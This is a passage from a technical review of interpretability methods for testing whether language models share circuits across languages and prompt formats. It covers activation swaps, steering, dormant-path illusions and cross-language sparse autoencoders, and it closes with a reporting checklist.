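In the steering tests between formats, directions from yes-or-no prompts mostly failed to raise ratings, which fits the rival explanation at least as well. In Gemma-3-12B, those directions did no better than random ones. The experimenters also trained a direction in a single attention head. Between tasks, moving the activation along it changed the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points, but between formats by only 0.002. The paper attributes this to "a missing steerable direction", which is close to saying that the head does not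 represent the judgement in the same way in both formats.

Swaps from yes-or-no prompts into rating prompts seldom worked either. Fewer than 7% of ratings rose to 4 or 5, except on response quality in Llama-3.1-8B (58.1%) and similarity in Gemma-3-12B (37.9%). The paper predicted this, on the grounds that five ratings compete for the transferred judgement. But competition cannot explain the result for grammaticality in Qwen2.5-7B, where activations from a confident Yes lowered the average rating from 2.29 to 1.65. Spreading probability evenly over the five ratings would have moved the average towards 3.

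The two explanations are hard to separate because they partly describe the same thing. In the first toy model, an English number signal has no effect on Spanish verbs. We could say that H's signal is specific to English, or that M accepts only Spanish signals for Spanish verbs. If the yes-or-no and rating formats share a judgement, good and bad texts should differ along the same direction in the core in each format's own runs. A researcher could find that direction from yes-or-no prompts alone, check that rating prompts also vary along it, and then swap only that direction. If this flips the verdict where the full swap failed, something else in the full pattern interfered.

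Some failures may have a simpler cause. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap did not change the probability of "entailment" at all, so the original verdict may have remained intact elsewhere in the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that a swap can fail because the model holds the same information in a second place, or because backup components take over. This is plausible here because the judge study suggests that larger models have several equivalent routes for the judgement. The entailment prompts also differ more between formats than the others do. The rating prompt ends with a question about consistency, while the other ends with "The relationship is:", so the swap may have placed activations on tokens with different roles.

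The paper does not report the ceiling, a swap between two yes-or-no prompts at the same components, which would help to separate these causes.

The flip rate also depends on how close the model was to changing its answer. In Gemma-3-27B, the positive answer on similarity already had a 31% probability before the swap. In Qwen2.5-14B, the swap raised the probability of the positive answer on reviews from 0.4% to 41%, a much larger change in the logits, but flipped only 31.2% of the verdicts. The Qwen swap still transferred a good deal of information, so calling it a failure would be misleading.

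Even the successful swaps in Qwen2.5-7B need another control. The model never answered "5", so the swap did not just carry over a finished rating. But every source text was highly rated. If activations from a badly rated text also changed No to Yes, the swap would be disrupting the verdict instead of transferring a judgement.

### Swaps that carry the answer or overwrite too much

A swap in a late layer can succeed because the activation already holds the source's answer. The name-completion task in GPT-2 small shows how to detect this. Suppose the prompts are:

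- Receiving: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (answer: Mary, the first name)
- Source: "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" (answer: Tom, the second name)

If the swap moves only the position of the correct name, the model should output John, the second name in the receiving prompt. If it moves the answer itself, the model should output Tom. If both prompts used Mary and John in the same order, the model would output John in either case, so the result would not show which had been moved.

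*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) found both position and name information in this model. Swapping one learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) moved the position in about 70% of cases. The name appeared from layer 9 onwards, so swapping at layer 9 instead could change what the swap tests.

A swap can also replace so much that the receiving prompt no longer affects the answer. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that such a result fits a trivial algorithm that returns the source prompt's answer whatever the receiving prompt is. Almost any model will match that algorithm if enough of its activations come from the source. A test can rule this out only if the predicted answer depends on both prompts. For example, a plural signal from English should produce "están" in one Spanish prompt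 and "comen" in another that needs a different verb. If the swap always produces the same word, it is changing more than grammatical number.

### Activating a dormant path

Swapping a single direction overwrites much less, but it can create a signal that neither run contained. Makelov and colleagues show that this can happen when the direction combines two others:

- a *disconnected* direction, which differs between the two runs but has no effect on later components
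- a *dormant* direction, which could change the output but has the same value in both runs

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 in the source run and −1 in the receiving run, but later components ignore it. The second would make the verb plural if it were positive, but it is 0 in both runs. The source activation is then (1, 0) and the receiving activation is (−1, 0). Swapping either coordinate alone does nothing, and neither does swapping the whole vector. But consider a swap along the diagonal direction **d** = (1, 1)/√2:

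**x**(new) = (−1, 0) + [(2, 0) · **d**] **d** = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, and the verb becomes plural. The difference in the first coordinate caused the swap to activate the second coordinate, which the model was not using to represent number.

MLPs are especially prone to this. They commonly have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of neuron space don't affect the MLP's output. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until swaps along it have the intended effect, can easily find a combination like the diagonal one. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction for name position in an MLP of GPT-2 small that contributes almost nothing to the hand-built circuit. They consider swaps in the residual stream less prone to the problem and give an example of one they believe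 is genuine.

They report a similar effect with facts. A swap along one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights, and both can change the fact a model outputs by activating a dormant path. This could explain why earlier researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

Their main check is to remove the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, then repeat the swap along what remains. In the example above, only the second coordinate remains, and the swap has no effect.

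Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this check can also reject a good direction. Their example is a network with three neurons, whose values for an input *x* are *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals *x*, and the third neuron carries the signal. Swapping that neuron's value from a run on 5 into a run on 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. But removing the part of the neuron's direction that the output weights ignore leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this direction changes the output only to 1.8, so the check would classify the neuron as an illusion even though it carries the signal.

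They also argue that the swaps in GPT-2's MLPs did not really succeed. These swaps gave the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, although one of them reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The logit difference can fall without changing the answer. For example, if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, the logit difference halves but the right name is still more likely. They also object that, in the factual experiment, each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair.

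The reply weakens the experimental evidence more than it weakens the warning. A swap that gives the predicted name 4% of the time would not mislead anyone who counted answers, and testing on new pairs would rule out many accidental directions. But the diagonal example still holds, and a direction can activate a dormant path consistently across all pairs.

Comparing a swap along one direction with a swap of the whole component is a useful extra check. If the first changes the answer but the second does not, the direction may be activating a dormant path, or the component may contain signals that normally cancel out. The check can miss a dormant path when the same component also has a genuine one. In the three-neuron network, a swap along an equal mixture of the first two neurons gives 5, just as swapping all three does. The problem is visible in the second neuron, which now has a value of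 2 although it was 0 in both runs.

### Similar features that are not interchangeable

Training a dictionary to make two languages look alike does not guarantee that the model can use one language's values in the other. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They used five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and kept only problems that a model solved in all six languages.

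At each chosen layer, they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a second one (GI-SAE) with an extra objective that rewards similar features for the same problem in different languages. They then took the features active in both languages, replaced their values in one language's run with those from the other's, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed at the end of the reasoning. Both runs solve the same problem, so if the features are interchangeable, the output should stay the same.

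GI-SAE made the languages' features more similar at nearly every layer, as measured by CKA, a score that compares the geometry of two sets of activations and ignores rotations. It made swaps less disruptive per shared feature at only 39 of 78 layers:

| Model | Average rise in CKA | Layers where swaps improved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
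| Phi-3-mini | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

Bogdanov and Huang suggest that whether GI-SAE helps depends on how many features the languages share in the ordinary autoencoder. It helped at 83% of layers where the languages shared 15% to 60% of features, but at only 6% of layers where they shared more. However, the first group consists of 20 Qwen layers, all of which improved, and four Phi layers, none of which did. The second consists of 16 Gemma layers, none of which improved, and one Qwen layer that did. Which model a layer comes from therefore predicts the result better than the amount of sharing does.

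Gemma is the clearest case of languages sharing features whose values are not interchangeable. Its languages shared 87% to 96% of their active features in the ordinary autoencoder, but swapping the values changed the most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. This is partly because more shared features mean more values to swap. Dividing the total disruption by the number of shared features corrects for this, but it can also make a more disruptive swap look better. At layers with little sharing, GI-SAE raised the average total disruption from 0.20 to 0.30 while doubling the number of shared features, so the average disruption per feature fell slightly.

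Another concern is that Bogdanov and Huang trained the autoencoders on normalised activations but ran the main swaps on raw ones. When they repeated the swaps with normalised activations at six layers, both Qwen results held, but three of the four Llama and Phi results reversed. The repeat produced no valid swaps for Gemma, so the striking Gemma result depends on the swaps with raw activations. A few coordinates with large raw values could activate the same features for almost any input, which would explain the high overlap.

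A swap that should leave the output unchanged can also succeed because the features hardly affect the output. To check for this, Bogdanov and Huang swapped in feature values from a different problem. These disrupted the output more than values from the same problem in 12 of 14 tests, which suggests that the shared features carry some information about the problem. But the difference was sometimes small. In one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the disruption per feature was 0.0092 for a different problem and 0.0081 for the same one. In Gemma with the ordinary autoencoder, values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than values from the same one.

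The most consistently shared features mainly marked the end of the answer, for example at the full stop after "29", so the successful swaps are weak evidence of shared reasoning. The same-language control swaps a run with itself, which cannot change anything, so it doesn't provide a useful ceiling. Swapping between two separately generated English solutions to the same problem would show how much disruption to expect without a change of language.

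### Choosing the next test

| Outcome of the swap | Explanations still open | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Fails between conditions but works within the receiving condition | Different encoding; later components reject the full pattern; mismatched positions | Match positions by role, then swap only a direction found in the receiving condition |
| Fails within the receiving condition too | Wrong place; a second copy of the information; backup components | Swap more components or a whole span together |
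| Changes the probability but not the answer | Partial transfer; a strong initial preference | Compare the change in logits with a within-condition swap on equally close cases |
| Works in only one direction | One condition can read both encodings; unequal ceilings | Measure the ceiling in both directions, then compare the directions each condition uses |
| Gives the source's own answer | The layer is too late; the swap carries the whole output | Use an earlier layer and prompts for which the variable and the finished answer predict different words |
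| Gives the predicted answer with any source | Disruption; a default answer | Use sources with the opposite value of the variable |
| Gives the same answer for every receiving prompt | The swap overwrites too much | Swap less, and vary what the receiving prompt should contribute |
| Works for one direction but not for the whole component | A dormant path; signals that normally cancel | Test new pairs and look for values that neither run contains |
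| Leaves the output unchanged, as predicted | Interchangeable content; features with little effect | Swap in values from a different problem, which should change the output |

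## Checking two published claims of shared circuits across languages

Gidi and colleagues count two studies among the closest predecessors of their own, one comparing English with Chinese and the other English with Spanish. Both make a good case for some kind of sharing, but neither includes all the checks described so far. A missing check leaves a claim unproven, but it isn't evidence that the claim is wrong.

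### Name completion in English and Chinese

In *The Same But Different*, Zhang and colleagues tested BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 384 attention heads, on the name-completion task. They had ChatGPT translate 15 English templates and the names into Chinese, and native speakers checked the translations. BLOOM ranked the right name higher on 100% of English prompts and 95% of Chinese ones.

To find the important heads, they used a method that needs no corrupted prompts. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, treat each vector in the residual stream as a sum of terms and give the most credit to the terms closest to the sum. If **z** is one term and **y** is the sum, then

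proximity(**z**) = max(‖**y**‖ − ‖**z** − **y**‖, 0)

importance(**z**) = proximity(**z**) / total proximity of all terms

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Take the terms (3, 2), (2, 0) and (−1, 0), which sum to (4, 2). The sum has length 6, and the terms are at distances 1, 4 and 7 from it. Their proximities are 5, 2 and 0, so their importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The method works backwards from the prediction and keeps every connection whose importance exceeds a threshold. A head counts as active on a prompt if at least one of its connections remains.

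Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.03 and calculated how often each head was active over 50 prompts per language. The English and Chinese frequencies had a Pearson correlation of 0.72. As a control, they compared English name completion with an English past-tense task, and the correlation was 0.48. Changing the language therefore altered the active heads less than changing the task did.

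They then used path patching to find the heads that affect the answer, and checked each head's role with the tests used for the original English circuit. One test measures where a head attends in a sequence of random tokens. Their diagram of the BLOOM circuit has 38 heads in six roles, and most have the same role in both languages. Two random sets of 35 heads would share only about three. These results are the study's best evidence because they combine interventions with a check of what the heads do.

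| Check | What the study did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task matching | Checked translations, high accuracy in both languages | Little for this task |
| Alignment | Single-token names, positions labelled by role in the circuit | Positions in the head frequencies |
| Threshold | The same importance threshold in both languages | Faithfulness of either circuit |
| Chance floor | An unrelated English task | An unrelated task with a similar sentence layout |
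| Repeatability ceiling | None | A comparison of two samples from one language |
| Unit | Heads and their roles | Overlap of edges or signals |
| Cross-condition faithfulness | None | Tests in both directions |
| Swap | None | Swaps within and between languages |

The ceiling would make the 0.72 much easier to interpret. A head that is active on half of all prompts has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points with 50 prompts, which is small if the frequencies range from 0% to 100%. Two samples of English prompts would therefore probably correlate above 0.9. If the ceiling is 0.95 and the control is the floor, the rescaled score is (0.72 − 0.48)/(0.95 − 0.48) = 0.51. This suggests a real difference between the two prompt sets. Language may not be the only cause, since the Chinese example puts the object before the verb and ends in "gave", while the English one ends in "to".

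The control that sets the floor is demanding because it keeps the language the same. But its prompts are much shorter and have no names, so some of the heads that differ may respond to the layout of the sentence.

A better control would be a prompt with three different names, such as "When Susan and Mary went to the bar, Anna gave a drink to". Ferrando and Voita used prompts like this in GPT-2 small and found several heads outside the known circuit that were active on nearly every name-completion prompt. These heads disappeared from the results after subtracting how often each head was active on three-name prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that many of the heads their two English tasks share are similarly generic, and the same subtraction in English and Chinese would test that suspicion.

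The frequencies may also miss suppressing heads, because a term that points away from the sum, like (−1, 0) in the example, gets no credit. Path patching does find such heads, and the BLOOM circuit includes three of them.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BLOOM uses a single circuit for both languages. Their results support this if "a single circuit" means shared components with similar roles. They also found some evidence of shared wiring, since path patching traces influence from one head to another, but they did not score how much these connections overlap. They did not test whether the shared components are sufficient or whether their content is exchangeable between languages. Franco and colleagues found that a model reused heads across languages, often with language-specific signals, and the BLOOM results do not rule out the same arrangement in that model.

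### Two models that learned different languages

Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of the same architecture. CPM was weaker at the task. It ranked the right name above the wrong one on 84.5% of prompts, but the right name was its most likely next token on only 57.5%.

Most of the roles appeared in both models. One difference was that GPT-2 had negative name movers, while CPM had a copy suppression head. That head lowers the repeated name's logit using information it receives directly from the heads that detect the repetition, rather than through the inhibition heads.

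Since the two models have no components in common, the comparison can support only the claim that their components play similar roles. It is also somewhat biased towards that result, because the researchers looked for roles already known from the English circuit. But they also found a head outside that list, so the search could detect some differences.

A fair test of sufficiency would measure each circuit's faithfulness in its own model. Both circuits could be faithful and implement the same algorithm, even though neither could run in the other model.

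### Past tense in English but not in Chinese

The second experiment tests a case where one language needs an extra step. The English prompts have the form "Now I walk. Yesterday I also", and the answer is "walked". Chinese verbs do not change in this sentence pattern, so the Chinese answer is a copy of the first verb.

BLOOM's top answer was the right Chinese verb only 12.9% of the time, so Zhang and colleagues switched to Qwen2-0.5B-instruct. Qwen2's top answer was right for 58.1% of the 62 English verbs and 25.8% of their Chinese translations. They also published English and Chinese name-completion circuits for Qwen2, but the head correlations of 0.72 and 0.48 come from BLOOM.

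Three heads in layer 21 promote the verb that the model should copy, in any of its forms. Setting their output to zero lowered the correct verb's rank among next tokens by an average of 142 places in English and 202 in Chinese. The heads therefore seem to matter in both languages, though the paper gives no comparison with random heads.

Two heads in layer 19 favour past-tense words. Disabling them raised English present-tense verbs by 83 places but hardly moved the correct past-tense verbs. In Chinese, the correct verb rose by fewer than five places. The heads apparently help in English by suppressing the present tense and do little in Chinese.

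The clearest difference came from disabling the MLPs in the last four layers:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| English: past form preferred to present form | 97.4% | 47.4% |
| English: right verb is the top answer | 58.1% | 17.7% |
| Chinese: right verb is the top answer | about 25% | 24.2% |

After the ablation, the model's choice between "walk" and "walked" was no better than guessing. The Chinese result also shows that the ablation did not simply break the model.

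The low Chinese accuracy cannot explain the whole contrast. The percentages imply that, out of 62 verbs, correct answers fell from 36 to 11 in English and from about 16 to 15 in Chinese. If the Chinese count had fallen by the same proportion as the English count, only about five correct answers would have remained. Still, 16 is a small number of verbs, and they may be the easiest to copy.

Zhang and colleagues describe the late MLPs as language-specific components that the model uses when a language requires them. The evidence that they help with the English past tense is good, but the experiment changes both the language and the operation. An English prompt that only requires copying the verb, such as "Now I walk. Today I also", would separate the two. If the model still copies "walk" after the ablation, the MLPs are needed for inflection, not for English in general. Testing a second language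 with a marked past tense, such as Spanish, would then show whether they are specific to English.

Path patching was also possible only in English, because the Chinese verb gives no pair of competing answers. A component that matters only in Chinese would have been easy to miss.

### Agreement in English and Spanish

In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà traced the signal for grammatical number in Gemma 2B from the component that writes it to one that reads it. The English and Spanish sentences both contain a relative clause, as in "The executive that embarrassed", and the model has to choose between verb forms such as "has" and "have". Ferrando and Costa-jussà chose Gemma partly because its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens contains many whole non-English words, and they dropped Spanish words that were still split into multiple tokens.

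Patching gave similar results in both languages. Information about the subject reaches the last token through attention in layer 13, mainly head 7, and the later MLPs turn it into a preference for a verb form. The first principal component of the head's output, the direction along which it varies most, separates singular subjects from plural ones.

One neuron in the layer 13 MLP, number 2069, reads this signal. Gemma's MLPs are gated, so each neuron's value is a product of two readings of the residual stream:

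neuron value = g(**x** · **w**(gate)) × (**x** · **w**(in))

Here **x** is the vector the MLP receives, **w**(gate) and **w**(in) are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and g is the activation function. If the first factor is 2 and the second is +1.5 for a plural subject and −1.5 for a singular one, the neuron's value is +3 or −3. The same output weights then push towards plural forms in one case and singular forms in the other. Neuron 2069 works this way in both languages for the forms of "to be" and "to have" in the datasets.

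In the steering experiment, the researchers reversed the number of Spanish verbs by scaling the English principal component by a strength α and adding it to or subtracting it from the head's output at the last token. In a published example, the Spanish forms of "to be" among the ten most likely next tokens changed from the singular "era", "es" and "fue" to the plural "son" and "eran". No English verb appeared, so the direction did not carry over a whole English word in this example. The most likely tokens before and after steering were words such as "se" and "de", so a reversed preference does not mean the plural verb became the model's top prediction.

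| Check | What the study did | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task matching | The same sentence pattern and the same two verbs | Other verbs and constructions |
| Alignment | Single-token words, heads patched at the last token | Heads that act at earlier tokens |
| Threshold | Ranked components by their effects | A circuit with measured faithfulness |
| Chance floor | None | An unrelated task and a random direction |
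| Repeatability ceiling | None | Split halves and a Spanish direction used on Spanish |
| Unit | Heads, neurons and a direction | A score for the similarity of the two directions |
| Cross-condition faithfulness | None | Tests in both directions |
| Swap | Steering from English to Spanish | A true swap, and transfer from Spanish to English |

The random direction is an important control because the researchers chose α on a validation set, and many directions could change the verb if the push is strong enough. The opposite effects of adding and subtracting do not rule this out, since any direction with a roughly linear effect on the verb would produce them.

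But the control would probably support the paper's claim. A random direction in Gemma 2B's 2,048-dimensional residual stream typically has only about 2% of its length along any given direction, so at the same α it should affect number much less.

The steering strength α also matters. If α moves the activation further than the natural gap between singular and plural subjects, the result shows that the direction affects Spanish verbs, but not that English values work unchanged in Spanish. A swap along the same direction would test this with values from real English sentences. Steering Spanish with a direction found in Spanish would give an upper bound for comparison.

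Some of the study's results count against a completely shared mechanism. The layer 17 MLP contributes more in Spanish than in English, and one of its neurons promotes plural forms in several languages other than English. Neuron 2069 also promotes a few non-English plurals, including "continúan", when its value is negative, as it is for singular subjects, so it promotes the wrong form of those verbs. The layer 17 neuron promotes "continúan" for plural subjects, so it may partly correct this error. Testing only "to be" and "to have" could therefore make the mechanisms in the two languages look more alike than they are.

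The result mostly replicated in other Gemma models. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have one head that writes grammatical number along a single direction. In Gemma 2 2B, however, steering with the English direction reversed the preference when the Spanish subject was plural but only weakened it when the subject was singular. The paper reports no steering for Gemma 7B.

The results support shared components and partly support shared wiring, because the same head feeds the same neuron in both languages. The support for exchangeable content is good but incomplete, as it covers only the direction from English to Spanish and two verbs. The results do not test sufficiency. The Chinese study is nearly the reverse, with better evidence about the roles of many heads but none about whether their signals are exchangeable.

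Boguraev and colleagues write that studies of this kind only locate behaviour in components, which understates a result based on a direction. Their own experiments include controls that the Spanish study lacks. In four other models, they trained a one-dimensional swap on one language and tested it on held-out pairs in that language and in others. As controls, they also tested it on unrelated answers and different constructions. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than in both controls. This makes the Spanish result more believable, although it does not test the direction in Gemma.

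### A reporting list for a new comparison

Researchers should fix any choice that could change the conclusion before they see the results. Ferrando and Voita show that even a small choice can matter. In the later-year task, the starting year in the contrast prompt can end in 01 or 00. If it ends in 01, the model still has to find a larger number, so the heads that make the comparison stay active and the contrast doesn't reveal them. The contrast does reveal them if the year ends in 00, because they become less active.

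Researchers can still explore on a pilot set of prompts, provided the final results come from prompts they have not used. If compute is limited, the best additions to an ordinary overlap study are a split-half ceiling, one unrelated task and a swap with a within-language control. Together, these would have settled most of the doubts about the two studies above.

| Step | Fix before seeing the results | Report with the results |
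|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sense of sameness, the unit, and the result that would count against the claim | Any later change and the reason for it |
| Prompts | Templates and their proportions, the word that changes, the competing answers | Example prompts, and the overlap between templates within one language |
| Filtering | Rules for accuracy and tokenization, and the minimum number of prompts | Prompts kept in each condition, and separate results for errors if there are enough |
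| Positions | Roles, span boundaries and the rule for split words | The effect of moving the patch by one token, and overlap in early, middle and late layers |
| Search | Method, recovery measure, type of ablation, range of sizes and thresholds | The full model's clean and corrupted scores, and each circuit's faithfulness and size after pruning |
| Overlap | Score, cut-offs and treatment of signs | Observed overlap at every size, and the underlying edge or head scores |
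| Baselines | An unrelated task with a similar layout, and random splits with equal sample sizes | Floor and ceiling for each unit |
| Cross-condition test | Held-out prompts and an unrelated circuit of the same size | Both faithfulness scores and their ratio, in each direction |
| Swap | Variable, location, candidate layers, predicted word, and the rule for choosing any steering strength | The share of each outcome, including source-language words, for matched, within-language and unrelated sources |
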